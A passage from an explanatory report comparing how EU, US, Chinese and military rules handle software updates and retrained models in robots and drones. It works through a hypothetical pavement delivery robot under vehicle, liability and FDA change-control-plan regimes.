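The regulation lists person detectors separately, in Part B. Makers can assess Part B products without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements. Few learned detectors are likely to qualify until suitable AI standards exist, so for these devices the disagreement may matter more in a few years than in January 2027.

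The narrow reading would also produce an odd result for updates. Suppose one maker retrains a humanoid's force limiter every month and releases each new version as a locked model, while another lets its limiter make small adjustments in use. The monthly releases could change the robot's behaviour more, but only the self-adjusting limiter would need assessment by a notified body.

### The missing official guide

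The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation but has not yet settled the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour". The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) described a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. The leader of the subgroup on that subject wrote a basic proposal for the others to comment on. Another subgroup had met twice about substantial modification and made slow progress.

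On 5 November 2026, the Commission's machinery expert group endorsed four chapters of the guide, covering seating, vibration, overhead power lines, and protection against corruption of software and data. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions and was still finishing its notes on autonomous mobile machines. The Commission planned to publish the complete guide by the end of the year.

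Even a finished guide would not be binding. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records a discussion about seat belts in which member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. According to IBF Solutions, four industry associations, including those for construction equipment and machine tools, have asked the EU to postpone the categories for self-evolving behaviour.

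### How the AI Act treats changes

The EU AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment.

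A change can meet this definition even if the robot needs no new guards. The definition could therefore cover the humanoid that grips too hard, if the update made a high-risk system less accurate or robust than the Act requires.

The Act also makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could, for example, document that a person detector will adjust to the lighting in each warehouse and specify how far its performance may vary.

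In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the Act applies to machinery. It delays the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027.

The amendments also move machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. Only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, mainly those on classification and real-world testing, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add the Act's substantive requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation. The move to Section B was a late and contentious addition, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

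The AI Act's rules on changes may not carry over to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the annex of the Machinery Regulation that contains its safety requirements. But the AI Act's exception for predetermined changes is part of its assessment procedures, not its substantive requirements. The Machinery Regulation defines substantial modification in one of its main articles, which the Commission cannot rewrite by amending an annex. The definition based on guards and stability will therefore probably still apply to robots that count as machinery, without the AI Act's exception for systems that continue to learn.

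The AI Act's own rules could still apply to some home robots. The Machinery Regulation does not cover a humanoid that counts as a household appliance with a radio connection. The EU's radio equipment rules do, and they remain in Section A, so the Act would apply directly to an AI safety component that needed third-party assessment. Two similar humanoids, one sold to factories and one to families, could therefore face different tests for the same update.

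The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. According to a recital, an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance do not qualify. A maker might therefore describe a model that steers around people as a way to finish deliveries faster, even if people rely on it for their safety.

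There are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet, but EUROGIP points out that the regulation's safety requirements still apply in full. Until such standards exist, robot makers will be able to use those adopted under the AI Act.

### Liability for updates and continued learning

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. It covers products that go on the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product.

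Suppose a company sells a home robot in 2027, an update in 2029 makes it worse at noticing small children, and the robot then knocks a child over. Under the 1985 directive, the company could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the robot. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control. It also removes the defence if the manufacturer could have supplied an update necessary for safety but did not.

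The directive also covers learning. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A recital adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer could not escape liability merely by showing that nobody had programmed the robot to act as it did.

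People normally lose the right to claim ten years after a product goes on the market, but the period starts again when someone makes a substantially modified version available. According to another recital, an update or continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification. Someone other than the maker who modifies a product this way, outside the maker's control, can become liable as the manufacturer.

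A planned update may therefore need no new assessment under the Machinery Regulation and still make its maker liable. This gives makers a financial reason to test updates that no authority will examine. But liability applies only after someone is harmed, and that person may struggle to prove that a particular model version caused the harm. To help, the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

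### Compulsory security updates

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to keep updating connected products. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. It covers many robots, but not cars or medical devices with their own cybersecurity rules.

A robot maker will have to fix security vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The maker must generally provide security updates for free. Where technically feasible, it must also issue them separately from updates that change functions. An owner could then install a security fix without also changing how the robot walks.

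Under the Act's own test, a change is a substantial modification if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements or alters its intended purpose. According to a recital, a security update that only reduces cybersecurity risk should not count. Without this exception, makers might hesitate to fix a vulnerability because the fix could require a new assessment.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one. This Act does not require them to report that a retrained model has become clumsier, because it deals with security rather than behaviour.

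The Machinery Regulation's requirements on software corruption apply almost eleven months before most of the Cyber Resilience Act. Many of the position papers sent to the European Commission called for a delay to these requirements so that both sets of rules would apply from the same date. In April 2026, the Commission said it did not foresee a delay.

### The United States

In the United States, makers of robots for factories, warehouses and homes generally need no federal approval to sell them or update their software. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers rather than robot makers. It has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on broader rules, such as those for machine guards, and on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

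If an update made a warehouse robot dangerous, OSHA could penalise the warehouse operator, even though the robot's maker wrote the software. Employers must report deaths and some serious injuries, but they do not have to report which model version a robot was running.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates home robots. A company must tell the agency within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The agency can then seek a recall. As with American cars, federal control over a bad update mostly begins after someone notices the problem.

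Voluntary standards fill part of the gap. In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, to add cybersecurity and more detailed requirements for safety functions. The American robotics association published a US version. Engineers who follow these standards normally repeat the risk assessment after a significant change to a robot installation. This could cover a retrained model, but someone still has to judge whether the retraining was significant.

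Industrial robot standards fit humanoids poorly because they generally assume that a robot is safe once it stops. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced.

### China

China has approached humanoids mainly through technical standards and industrial policy. In 2024, industry bodies in Shanghai published voluntary guidelines on governing humanoid robots. The industry ministry later set up a technical committee on standards for humanoids and embodied AI. In early 2026, the committee published a framework that includes safety and ethics. The framework organises the standards that China plans to write, but does not require companies to seek approval before updating a robot.

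Since 2025, Chinese carmakers have had to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before releasing them. Humanoid makers do not appear to have a comparable duty. Several Chinese companies now sell both cars and humanoids, so the same company might have to file an update to its car's driving model but not an update to the model that controls its humanoid.

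## Software changes in drones

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe examine a drone more closely the more harm it could do. They consider its weight and speed, the people underneath it, and whether the pilot can see it. The same update may therefore need government approval on one drone but not on another.

Drones range from a camera drone weighing just under 900 grams, which a surveyor keeps in sight while photographing roofs, to a delivery drone such as Amazon's MK30. The MK30 carries up to 5 pounds at up to 73 miles an hour and serves customers within about 7.5 miles, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

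### A surveyor's drone in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones of up to 55 pounds under Part 107, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. For ordinary flights, the FAA does not approve the drone's design, so an update that changes how the drone avoids branches does not affect any approval. The pilot needs a certificate, normally has to keep the drone in sight, and must check before flying that it is in a safe condition. After an update, the pilot is still responsible for deciding that the drone is safe, but has no practical way to inspect the new software.

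The rules are stricter for flights over people. eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings*, the official online text, sets out four categories:

| Category | Main condition | Who vouches for the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less, with no exposed rotors that would cut skin | The pilot |
| 2 | Injures less on impact than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) | The maker, in a declaration the FAA accepts |
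| 3 | The same test at 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), with no flights over open-air crowds | The maker, in a declaration the FAA accepts |
| 4 | Has an FAA airworthiness certificate | The FAA |

In a declaration for Category 2 or 3, the maker lists the drones by serial number, names the accepted test method it used and states that it has found no safety defects. It must also tell pilots which modifications leave the drone within its category. This works a little like the FDA's change control plans, except that the maker does not have to describe how it will test each future change. The maker must give the reason for any amendment to the declaration.

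Suppose an update raises the top speed of the surveyor's drone from 15 metres a second to 20. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the drone has 78% more at its new top speed, and the earlier impact tests may no longer be valid. If an update made the drone crash twice as often but no harder, the drone would still pass the impact test. Only the ban on safety defects would cover that change, but someone would have to recognise the defect. The FAA can rescind a declaration, normally after giving the maker 30 days to show that the drone complies.

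### A delivery drone in the United States

A company that delivers packages by drone beyond the pilot's sight currently needs several FAA approvals, including one for the aircraft. The most comprehensive aircraft approval is a type certificate. The criteria that FAA (2022) published for certifying one delivery drone, the Wingcopter 198, rely on flight tests of durability and reliability. Such criteria also require the maker to test software that could affect safety and to track changes to it. After certification, the FAA must approve any major change to the design, which means any change that appreciably affects reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness.

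Amazon's MK30 drone flies under an exemption from type certification, but Amazon still needs permission for some updates. In January 2025 the company paused deliveries because dust could disturb the sensor that measures the drone's height above the ground. Amazon wrote a software fix, which the FAA approved before flights resumed that spring. Amazon needed the approval even though it had stopped flying voluntarily, according to heise online's *After a break of over two months*. Waymo needed no such federal approval before it sent out its school bus fix.

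Two MK30 drones had crashed earlier, in December 2024, at Amazon's test range in Oregon while the company was trying out new software. Bloomberg reported that rain had interfered with the sensors, but FLYING notes that the NTSB found no rain in the area that day. According to the copy of the NTSB's record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the probable cause of one crash was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The case shows why a regulator might want to review updates before release, but it supports testing before release more clearly than government approval, because Amazon's own testing exposed the fault away from customers.

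### The proposed Part 108

Part 108 would replace these case-by-case approvals for most drones flown beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and a 2024 law gave it 16 months to issue a final rule. The White House's regulatory office has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed its 7 December deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on which aircraft must give way to which and how they signal their positions, so those provisions may have changed more than the software provisions.

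The FAA's proposal covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including payload, and fly no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025). The maker would test its drone against industry consensus standards and submit a declaration of compliance instead of seeking a type certificate, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The FAA would accept or reject the declaration. The operator would separately need a permit for lower-risk flights or a certificate for higher-risk ones, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. A delivery company with a permit could fly up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds each, but would need a certificate to fly over the most densely populated areas.

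Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's summary, lists several provisions that bear on updates:

- Software must function properly and dependably, and the drone must have protection against cyberattack.
- Anyone who alters a drone must follow the maker's approved process.
- The maker must collect flight data, keep it for at least two years and give it to the FAA on request.
- The maker can test a modified design without FAA acceptance of its airworthiness, provided it has a flight-test permit and flies more than a mile from any group of ten or more people.

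Makers would also have to keep software records, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. An owner who installed another company's control model would probably break the rule on alterations unless the maker's process allowed it. The treatment of the maker's own updates depends largely on how the final rule and the consensus standards define a change that needs a new declaration. If they let the maker decide, Part 108 will resemble UN Regulation 156 but without the audited update system.

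The proposal also calls for at least 150 hours of flight testing for function and reliability. If a drone flies T hours without a failure, and failures would occur at a constant rate, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

−ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

After 150 hours without a failure, the drone could still fail as often as once every 50 hours. The test can catch gross faults, but most of the assurance has to come from the design and from experience in service. To show that the drone fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 drones flying five hours a day would take 60 days to reach that total. If the maker released new software every month, no version would reach it unless the maker could show that hours flown on earlier versions still counted.

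DRONELIFE (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio equipment, has proposed that applicants submit signed lists of a product's hardware, software and firmware components, and update them within 30 days of any change. The lists would identify each component's producer and place of production. The government could use them to spot code from a new supplier, but the entry for a control model might barely change if the same company retrained it in the same place.

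### Class marks and operating authorisations in Europe

The EU divides drone flights into three categories by risk. Open flights are low-risk and need no prior authorisation, specific flights are riskier, and certified flights carry risks close to those of crewed aviation. In the open category, a class mark from C0 to C4 shows where the drone may fly. The surveyor's drone would probably carry a C1 mark, which allows flights near people but not over crowds. C1 drones must weigh less than 900 grams or meet a limit on impact energy, and cannot fly faster than 19 metres a second.

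An update that raised a C1 drone's top speed to 20 metres a second would take it outside its class. If a notified body had examined the design, the maker would have to report any change that might affect compliance and get an addition to its certificate. If the maker had done its own assessment under harmonised standards, it would have to revise that assessment. Retraining the model that steers the drone around branches would usually affect neither the certificate nor the maker's assessment, because the C1 requirements do not include a test of obstacle avoidance.

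A software update can also qualify a drone for a class label after sale. In 2022 the Chinese company DJI obtained a C1 certificate for its Mavic 3, a drone it was already selling. Owners could install new firmware and then apply for the label.

The delivery drone falls into the specific category, so its operator needs an authorisation from a national aviation authority, usually based on the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The operator first scores the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It subtracts points for measures such as a parachute, then combines the result with the risk of meeting other aircraft. This gives a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator needs.

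Under version 2.5 of the method, a drone less than three metres across with a top speed of 33 metres a second has a ground risk score of 6 when it flies over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre. If safety measures take off two points and the air risk is low, the flight is at level III. An update that raised the top speed to 36 metres a second would put the drone in the next speed band and raise the level to IV. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would then normally have to verify the design. An update that completely retrained the model that picks landing spots would leave the score unchanged.

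The retraining could still require the operator to apply for authorisation again. EU law requires a new application when an operator makes a significant change to the operation or to the safety measures listed in its authorisation. Replacing the landing model could count as such a change if the authority had treated the model as a reason for lowering the risk. The operator first decides whether the change is significant, and it may depend on the maker to tell it what changed. Some operators also hold a certificate that lets them authorise certain operations themselves, so even a significant change may not go to the authority.

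### Why aviation wants models fixed before flight

The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety separates learned AI from learning AI, much as the FDA separates locked models from adaptive ones. The FAA thinks it can largely adapt existing assurance methods to learned systems, because engineers can evaluate each version before it flies. For a learning system, engineers would need some way to show that it remains safe as it changes.

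Aviation engineers assure a particular version of software. They trace each requirement to the code that meets it and to a test, and record which version they tested. This matters because testing alone cannot show that an airliner is safe enough. The target for the worst failures is about one in a billion flight hours, and by the formula above, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of flying without such a failure.

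This method is hard to apply even to a trained model whose weights are fixed, because nobody can trace individual weights to requirements. EASA and the industry have tried to replace that link with evidence about data and performance. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training data cover them, tests the model on data it has not seen, and checks that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one that finished training. If the weights change in flight, the test results and the check on the installed version no longer apply to the model in use.

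EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models trained before use. In November 2025 the agency turned its guidance into a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general requirements to fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a companion standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, on developing machine learning for aircraft. It also starts with models that stay fixed in operation.

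The argument against this caution is that a fixed model cannot adjust to damage or an unexpected load. In the 2000s, NASA tested a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that adapted in flight, hoping to help pilots control damaged aircraft. Adaptation can help, as it did for the small drone with the 350 g load, but it is hard for the FAA to know what else the model might learn. Limits on which numbers can change, or a separate safeguard that can take control, might eventually give the FAA enough evidence.

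Learning also makes it harder to pool evidence from a fleet. One hundred drones running the same model for 300 hours each produce 30,000 hours of evidence about that model. If each drone learns separately, there are only 300 hours of evidence about each model, and the model keeps changing during those hours.

A company can still retrain a fixed model between flights if it renews the evidence each time. The preference for fixed models applies only where someone must approve the design. In the United States, the surveyor's drone could learn in flight without FAA approval, as long as the pilot flew it safely and kept it away from people.

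### Testing military drones after a change

Civil drone approvals do not govern weapons. In the United States, the Department of Defense sets its own policy in Directive 3000.09. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected. It does not cover unarmed drones.

The directive requires realistic testing before use. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, the department must check that any later change has not weakened critical safety features. Testers repeat earlier tests on the new software, known as regression testing, and use automated tools where feasible. If the change creates a new operating state, such as a new condition under which the weapon can attack, that state may need its own tests. The Congressional Research Service reads the requirement as covering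 changes that result from machine learning, so a weapon could need new tests even if nobody had updated it.

Fully autonomous weapons also generally need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings differ enough to undermine the reasons for the original approval. Many attack drones are exempt from this review because an operator picks the target and the software only guides the final approach.

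The current text of the directive dates from January 2023. It was still in force in late February 2026, when OpenAI published terms from a contract with the department that cited the 2023 version by date. The department can revise the directive without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change.

Ukraine and Russia update their drones so often that repeated operational testing would be difficult. In June 2025 the British government said that technology on the front line in Ukraine was evolving every six weeks on average. That figure includes hardware, so it is only a rough guide to how often software changes. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2025 that Ukrainian developers favour small AI models that run on cheap onboard chips and can be retrained quickly as conditions change.

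Russian forces have also changed the software on Chinese consumer drones. Volunteer developers wrote firmware called 1001 that removes DJI's flight restrictions, and distributed it to people who used dedicated terminals to install it on drones for the front. In July 2025 the developers said that hackers had broken into the distribution servers and disabled the terminals. They said the firmware was intact, but the attack showed how one update channel could expose many drones at once.

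Neither country publishes figures on how often an update makes its own drones fail, so it is hard to judge how much harm the fast updates do. Waiting is also risky in a war, because a drone with month-old software may be useless against new jamming. Automated regression tests could fit into a six-week cycle, and perhaps into a single night. They would be much less useful for a retrained model that identifies targets, since the old tests may contain none of the vehicles, camouflage or decoys that prompted the retraining.

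## One update under the vehicle and medical device rules

In an invented example, a company sells robots that deliver groceries along pavements. It wants to send them an update that installs a retrained pedestrian detector, the model that finds people in the camera images, and raises their top speed from 6 km/h, a brisk walk, to 10 km/h, a slow jog.

None of the rules compared here was written for such a robot. UN Regulation 156 covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles. Its companion regulation on cyber security also covers some light quads with automated driving, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by the UK government's Vehicle Certification Agency. Neither regulation covers a machine that drives on the pavement. US vehicle safety law applies to vehicles made mainly for public roads, and the FDA regulates medical devices. The comparison therefore treats the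 robot, by analogy, first as a car and then as a medical device.

### How the detector and the speed interact

Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react after it detects someone, then slows by 2 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is

0.3v + v² / 4

This gives stopping distances of 1.2 metres at 6 km/h and 2.8 metres at 10 km/h. If the detector first detects a child 2 metres ahead, the robot stops in time at the old speed but hits the child at the new one. Even an improved detector may therefore not be good enough for the faster robot.

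Retraining a detector can also disrupt unchanged software that uses its output. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) examines this problem in self-driving systems, where a driving policy trained on one perception model's output may work less well with a new model. It compares retraining the policy, fine-tuning it, and adding a layer to connect it to the new model. If the delivery robot's new detector drew tighter outlines around people, the unchanged route planner might steer the robot closer to them. The company should therefore test the whole robot as well as the detector.

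*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted regression tests for minor changes, but says that changes to a robot's physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the system. The speed increase clearly exposes people to more danger, but it is harder to judge whether the retraining is minor. The vehicle and medical device rules handle that uncertainty differently.

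### Under UN vehicle approval

Suppose an authority approved the robot after tests in which it braked for dummies, and the approval file gives its top speed as 6 km/h.

The speed increase changes a value in the file, so the maker must apply for an extension and wait. According to SecureWorld, a cyber security site, the authority may accept that the robot still complies with its earlier approval or ask its technical service for a further test report. Here it would probably want braking tests at 10 km/h.

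The maker decides whether the detector also needs approval. If the robot still brakes for the dummies at 6 km/h, the maker may conclude that the old results hold, record its reasons and release the detector without applying for approval. It would have to release the detector separately, because a combined release would have to wait for the speed approval.

If the maker is wrong about the detector, the authority may not find out until robots start hitting people. It could then withdraw the approval or the certificate for the maker's update system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the EU law on vehicle approval and market surveillance, the European Commission can also fine a maker up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, which could come to €60 million for a fleet of 2,000 robots.

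UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) also requires the maker to have a way to tell a vehicle's user what a wireless update is for and which functions it changes. The user here would be the delivery company, so nobody would have to tell pedestrians that the robots were now faster.

### Under US self-certification and recall

In the United States, the maker decides about both changes. If a federal standard covered the robot's brakes, the maker itself would certify that the faster robot still met it. The maker would not have to show the government any test results and could send the whole release the same day. State or city limits on pavement speeds might still apply.

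If the maker later determines that the release created a safety defect, it must file a recall, even if it could restore the old speed wirelessly that evening. If it hides the defect, it risks being ordered to carry out a recall, as well as civil penalties that can exceed $100 million for a related series of violations.

A mistake about speed would be easier to discover than a mistake about the detector, because anyone with a stopwatch can check how fast a robot goes. If the new detector misses people in wheelchairs more often, each incident may look like bad luck, and a near miss may leave no record outside the company.

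### Under the ordinary FDA rule

If the robot is a medical device cleared under 510(k), the maker again judges first whether each change requires an application. It should apply for both, because each could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The FDA would then decide whether the changed robot is substantially equivalent to its predicate. It would probably want to see detector results on people who were not in the training data, and braking tests with the new detector at the new speed. Both changes have to wait for the decision, which the agency aims to make within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the maker's answers. Until then, pedestrians have to rely on the old detector, even if the new one is better.

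If the maker wrongly skipped the application, the FDA could seize the robots. Even after reviewing an application, the FDA could clear a bad detector, and it would then have to rely on injury reports and recalls, much as NHTSA does.

### Under a change control plan

Finally, suppose the FDA authorised a PCCP with the original robot. The plan lets the maker retrain the detector on new images of the same kind if the new version raises fewer false alarms, such as stopping for postboxes, and misses no more pedestrians than a set margin allows. The plan does not cover changes to the robot's speed.

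The maker tests the detector by the authorised method and, if it passes, can release it without asking the FDA. The speed increase still needs an application, so the maker must split the release, as it would under UN rules. But the FDA has already agreed to the detector tests, while under Regulation 156 the maker would largely decide for itself which tests were enough.

The plan's tests were designed for a robot that stops in 1.2 metres, so passing them is little evidence that it is safe at 10 km/h. The application for the higher speed would need evidence that the detector finds people at least 3 metres away. If the FDA cleared that speed, the old pass mark would also be too weak for future retraining, so the maker should ask to revise the plan in the same application.

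If the maker releases a detector that failed the tests, it faces the same sanctions as a maker that skipped an application. If the maker follows the plan and the detector still proves dangerous, the plan was inadequate. The maker must correct the problem, but the FDA is partly to blame because it authorised the tests.

| | UN vehicle approval | US self-certification and recall | Ordinary FDA rule | FDA rule with a PCCP |
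|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves | The vehicle type and the maker's update system | Nothing before sale | One version of the device | One version and a plan for listed changes |
| What triggers review | An update that affects the approval | A suspected safety defect | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The same, if the change is outside the plan |
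| Who applies the trigger | The maker, whose system the authority audits | The maker or NHTSA | The maker | The maker, using the authorised plan |
| Evidence before release | The maker's own assessment, plus any tests the authority requires for an extension | None that the government must see | Test results that the FDA reviews | Results that meet the plan's criteria, which the maker keeps |
| Duties after release | Keep update records and a valid system certificate | Report defects and correct them free of charge | Report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The same, plus any monitoring and notices in the plan |
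| Sanctions | Loss of approval or certificate; fines in the EU | Ordered recall; civil penalties | Seizure or a court order | The same, including for breaching the plan |

### The case for borrowing the plan

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) "the decisive instrument" for adaptive medical systems in the United States. A similar plan could serve the same purpose for robots that receive retrained models. The maker would also have to commit to a pass mark before it had an update it was eager to release.

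Some proposals for vehicles and robots come close to a PCCP. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith outlined one for automated vehicles in slides hosted by ASU College of Law (2014). A developer would publish its safety case, including test results and plans for monitoring and updating. Academics, consumer groups and competitors could criticise it, and the developer would respond. If the motor vehicle agency found the case reasonable, it would register vehicles that the developer certified as complying. Outsiders would see more than they do under a PCCP, whose public summary can omit trade secrets.

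Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, use the FDA's plans as a model for robots that keep learning. An authority would certify a region of acceptable behaviour, B, and inspectors would measure how far the robot's current state, S, had moved from it:

d(S, B) = the smallest distance from S to any point in B

The distance is zero while the robot stays inside the region. A retrained detector might keep it there, but a speed of 10 km/h would take it outside a region with a 6 km/h limit. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can calculate this distance as a single number, so inspectors would have to track indirect measures such as task performance and sensor logs.

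*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing the boundary on the robot itself. Software would check the effect of every action the control model generated and block any that exceeded the robot's authority. The robot could learn freely inside the boundary, but widening it would require the operator's digital signature. The detector could therefore retrain every night, while the speed limit would stay at 6 km/h until the operator signed an increase. Because the operator may want faster deliveries, a regulator would need some control over the signature.

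Both papers propose designs and offer little evidence from robots in ordinary use. Eide and Holt's paper comes from a company, Wybe Labs, and Qin and colleagues disclose that they built the system they use as an example.

### Open surroundings

London and Danks (2018) point out in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that performance standards assume a well-defined setting. An autonomous vehicle has to identify its own setting, and nobody can list all the possibilities beforehand. This seems to count against a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which relies on tests chosen in advance.

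Suppose the delivery company's test set contains 2,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in wheelchairs. The old detector misses 40 people, including one wheelchair user. The new one misses 43, including four wheelchair users. The overall miss rate rises only from 2% to 2.15%, well within a margin of one percentage point, but the rate for wheelchair users rises from 5% to 20%. A separate requirement for wheelchair users could catch this if the test set contained enough of them, but the maker has to think of each group first and may overlook some, such as children in Halloween costumes.

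The difference is partly one of degree, because medical software is also used with patients and scanners that its makers did not expect. But software that reads CT scans receives a known kind of image, while a delivery robot may encounter almost anything on a pavement.

London and Danks concluded that regulators should copy medicine more closely and test vehicles in stages, as in drug trials. A vehicle would go from simulation and closed tracks to supervised tests on real streets, and then to monitored use in the settings where it had proved reliable. The regulator would evaluate it again whenever the hardware, software or approved settings changed. A delivery truck that moved from a few fixed routes to any address in a city would need a new evaluation even if its software stayed the same.

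Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*. An authority would approve particular uses in particular settings and revise the list as evidence came in. In their example, a drone must land wherever it loses its wireless connection, and it might land on a delivery robot. Buildings weaken the signal, so an authority might allow the drone in a suburb and keep it out of the city centre. They call the FDA's drug procedures an "existence proof" that gradual certification can work, though they acknowledge that those procedures cannot be used directly for autonomous systems.

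In a later paper, *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) apply the method to an urban delivery robot. They find it implausible that one set of standards could suit every city for long enough to be useful. They want testers to create situations in which the robot is likely to fail, then monitor it closely on real streets.

Open surroundings are therefore a good reason to reject a plan that relies only on a fixed test set. A better plan for the delivery robot could name the districts where the new detector may operate, start with a few quiet streets and require the maker to add every near miss to the tests. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) similarly treats field evidence as a way to offset the uncertainty that remains when an automated vehicle enters service. Eide and Holt would also have the authority review the approval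 when the surroundings change, such as when a quiet street becomes a busy market, even if nobody has changed the robot.

Staged release still exposes people to a detector whose faults nobody fully knows. London and Danks admit that people on public roads, unlike patients in a drug trial, never agreed to take part. They argue that exposing them is more acceptable if a regulator has the power to stop the release.

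### No clinician on the pavement

A doctor who doubts a result from diagnostic software can order another test, but a pedestrian has no such protection from a delivery robot. At 10 km/h the robot travels 2.8 metres in a second, so a remote worker watching several robots could rarely stop one in time.

The lack of a clinician checking each decision is a reason to demand narrower margins in a robot's update plan and tests of the complete robot. The ten-point margin in the plan for Fibresolve, the lung software, would be indefensible for a pedestrian detector, because many of the extra misses could become collisions. But the lack of a clinician does not rule out approving changes in advance. The FDA already regulates devices that act without a doctor checking each decision, and in 2016 it approved a system that automatically adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin.

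### Delay and the burden of planning

Other critics oppose FDA-style approval for vehicles altogether. Jack Stilgoe, a lecturer at University College London, proposed that a regulator systematically test self-driving technology before release and monitor it afterwards. The libertarian magazine Reason replied that this would probably kill more people by delaying safer cars. The American Action Forum, a think tank, criticised premarket approval for focusing on predicting specific hazards. It classed such approval as what the risk theorist Aaron Wildavsky called anticipation, which tries to prevent harm by predicting it, as opposed to resilience, which means learning to recover from dangers nobody foresaw.

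Critics of premarket approval object to the delay it causes. That objection is much stronger for the detector than for the speed increase, because delaying a better detector could leave someone injured, whereas delaying the higher speed would mostly make groceries arrive later. A PCCP would let the detector go out promptly and make the speed increase wait, so it avoids much of the delay that critics object to.

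Writing a plan takes more work at the start. Brad Thompson, a lawyer, told the trade publication BioWorld that the FDA's draft guidance on plans "hugely increases the burden on developers to plan ahead". A small robot company might find it easier to apply separately for each change, or to stop retraining its models.

### Who would authorise the plan

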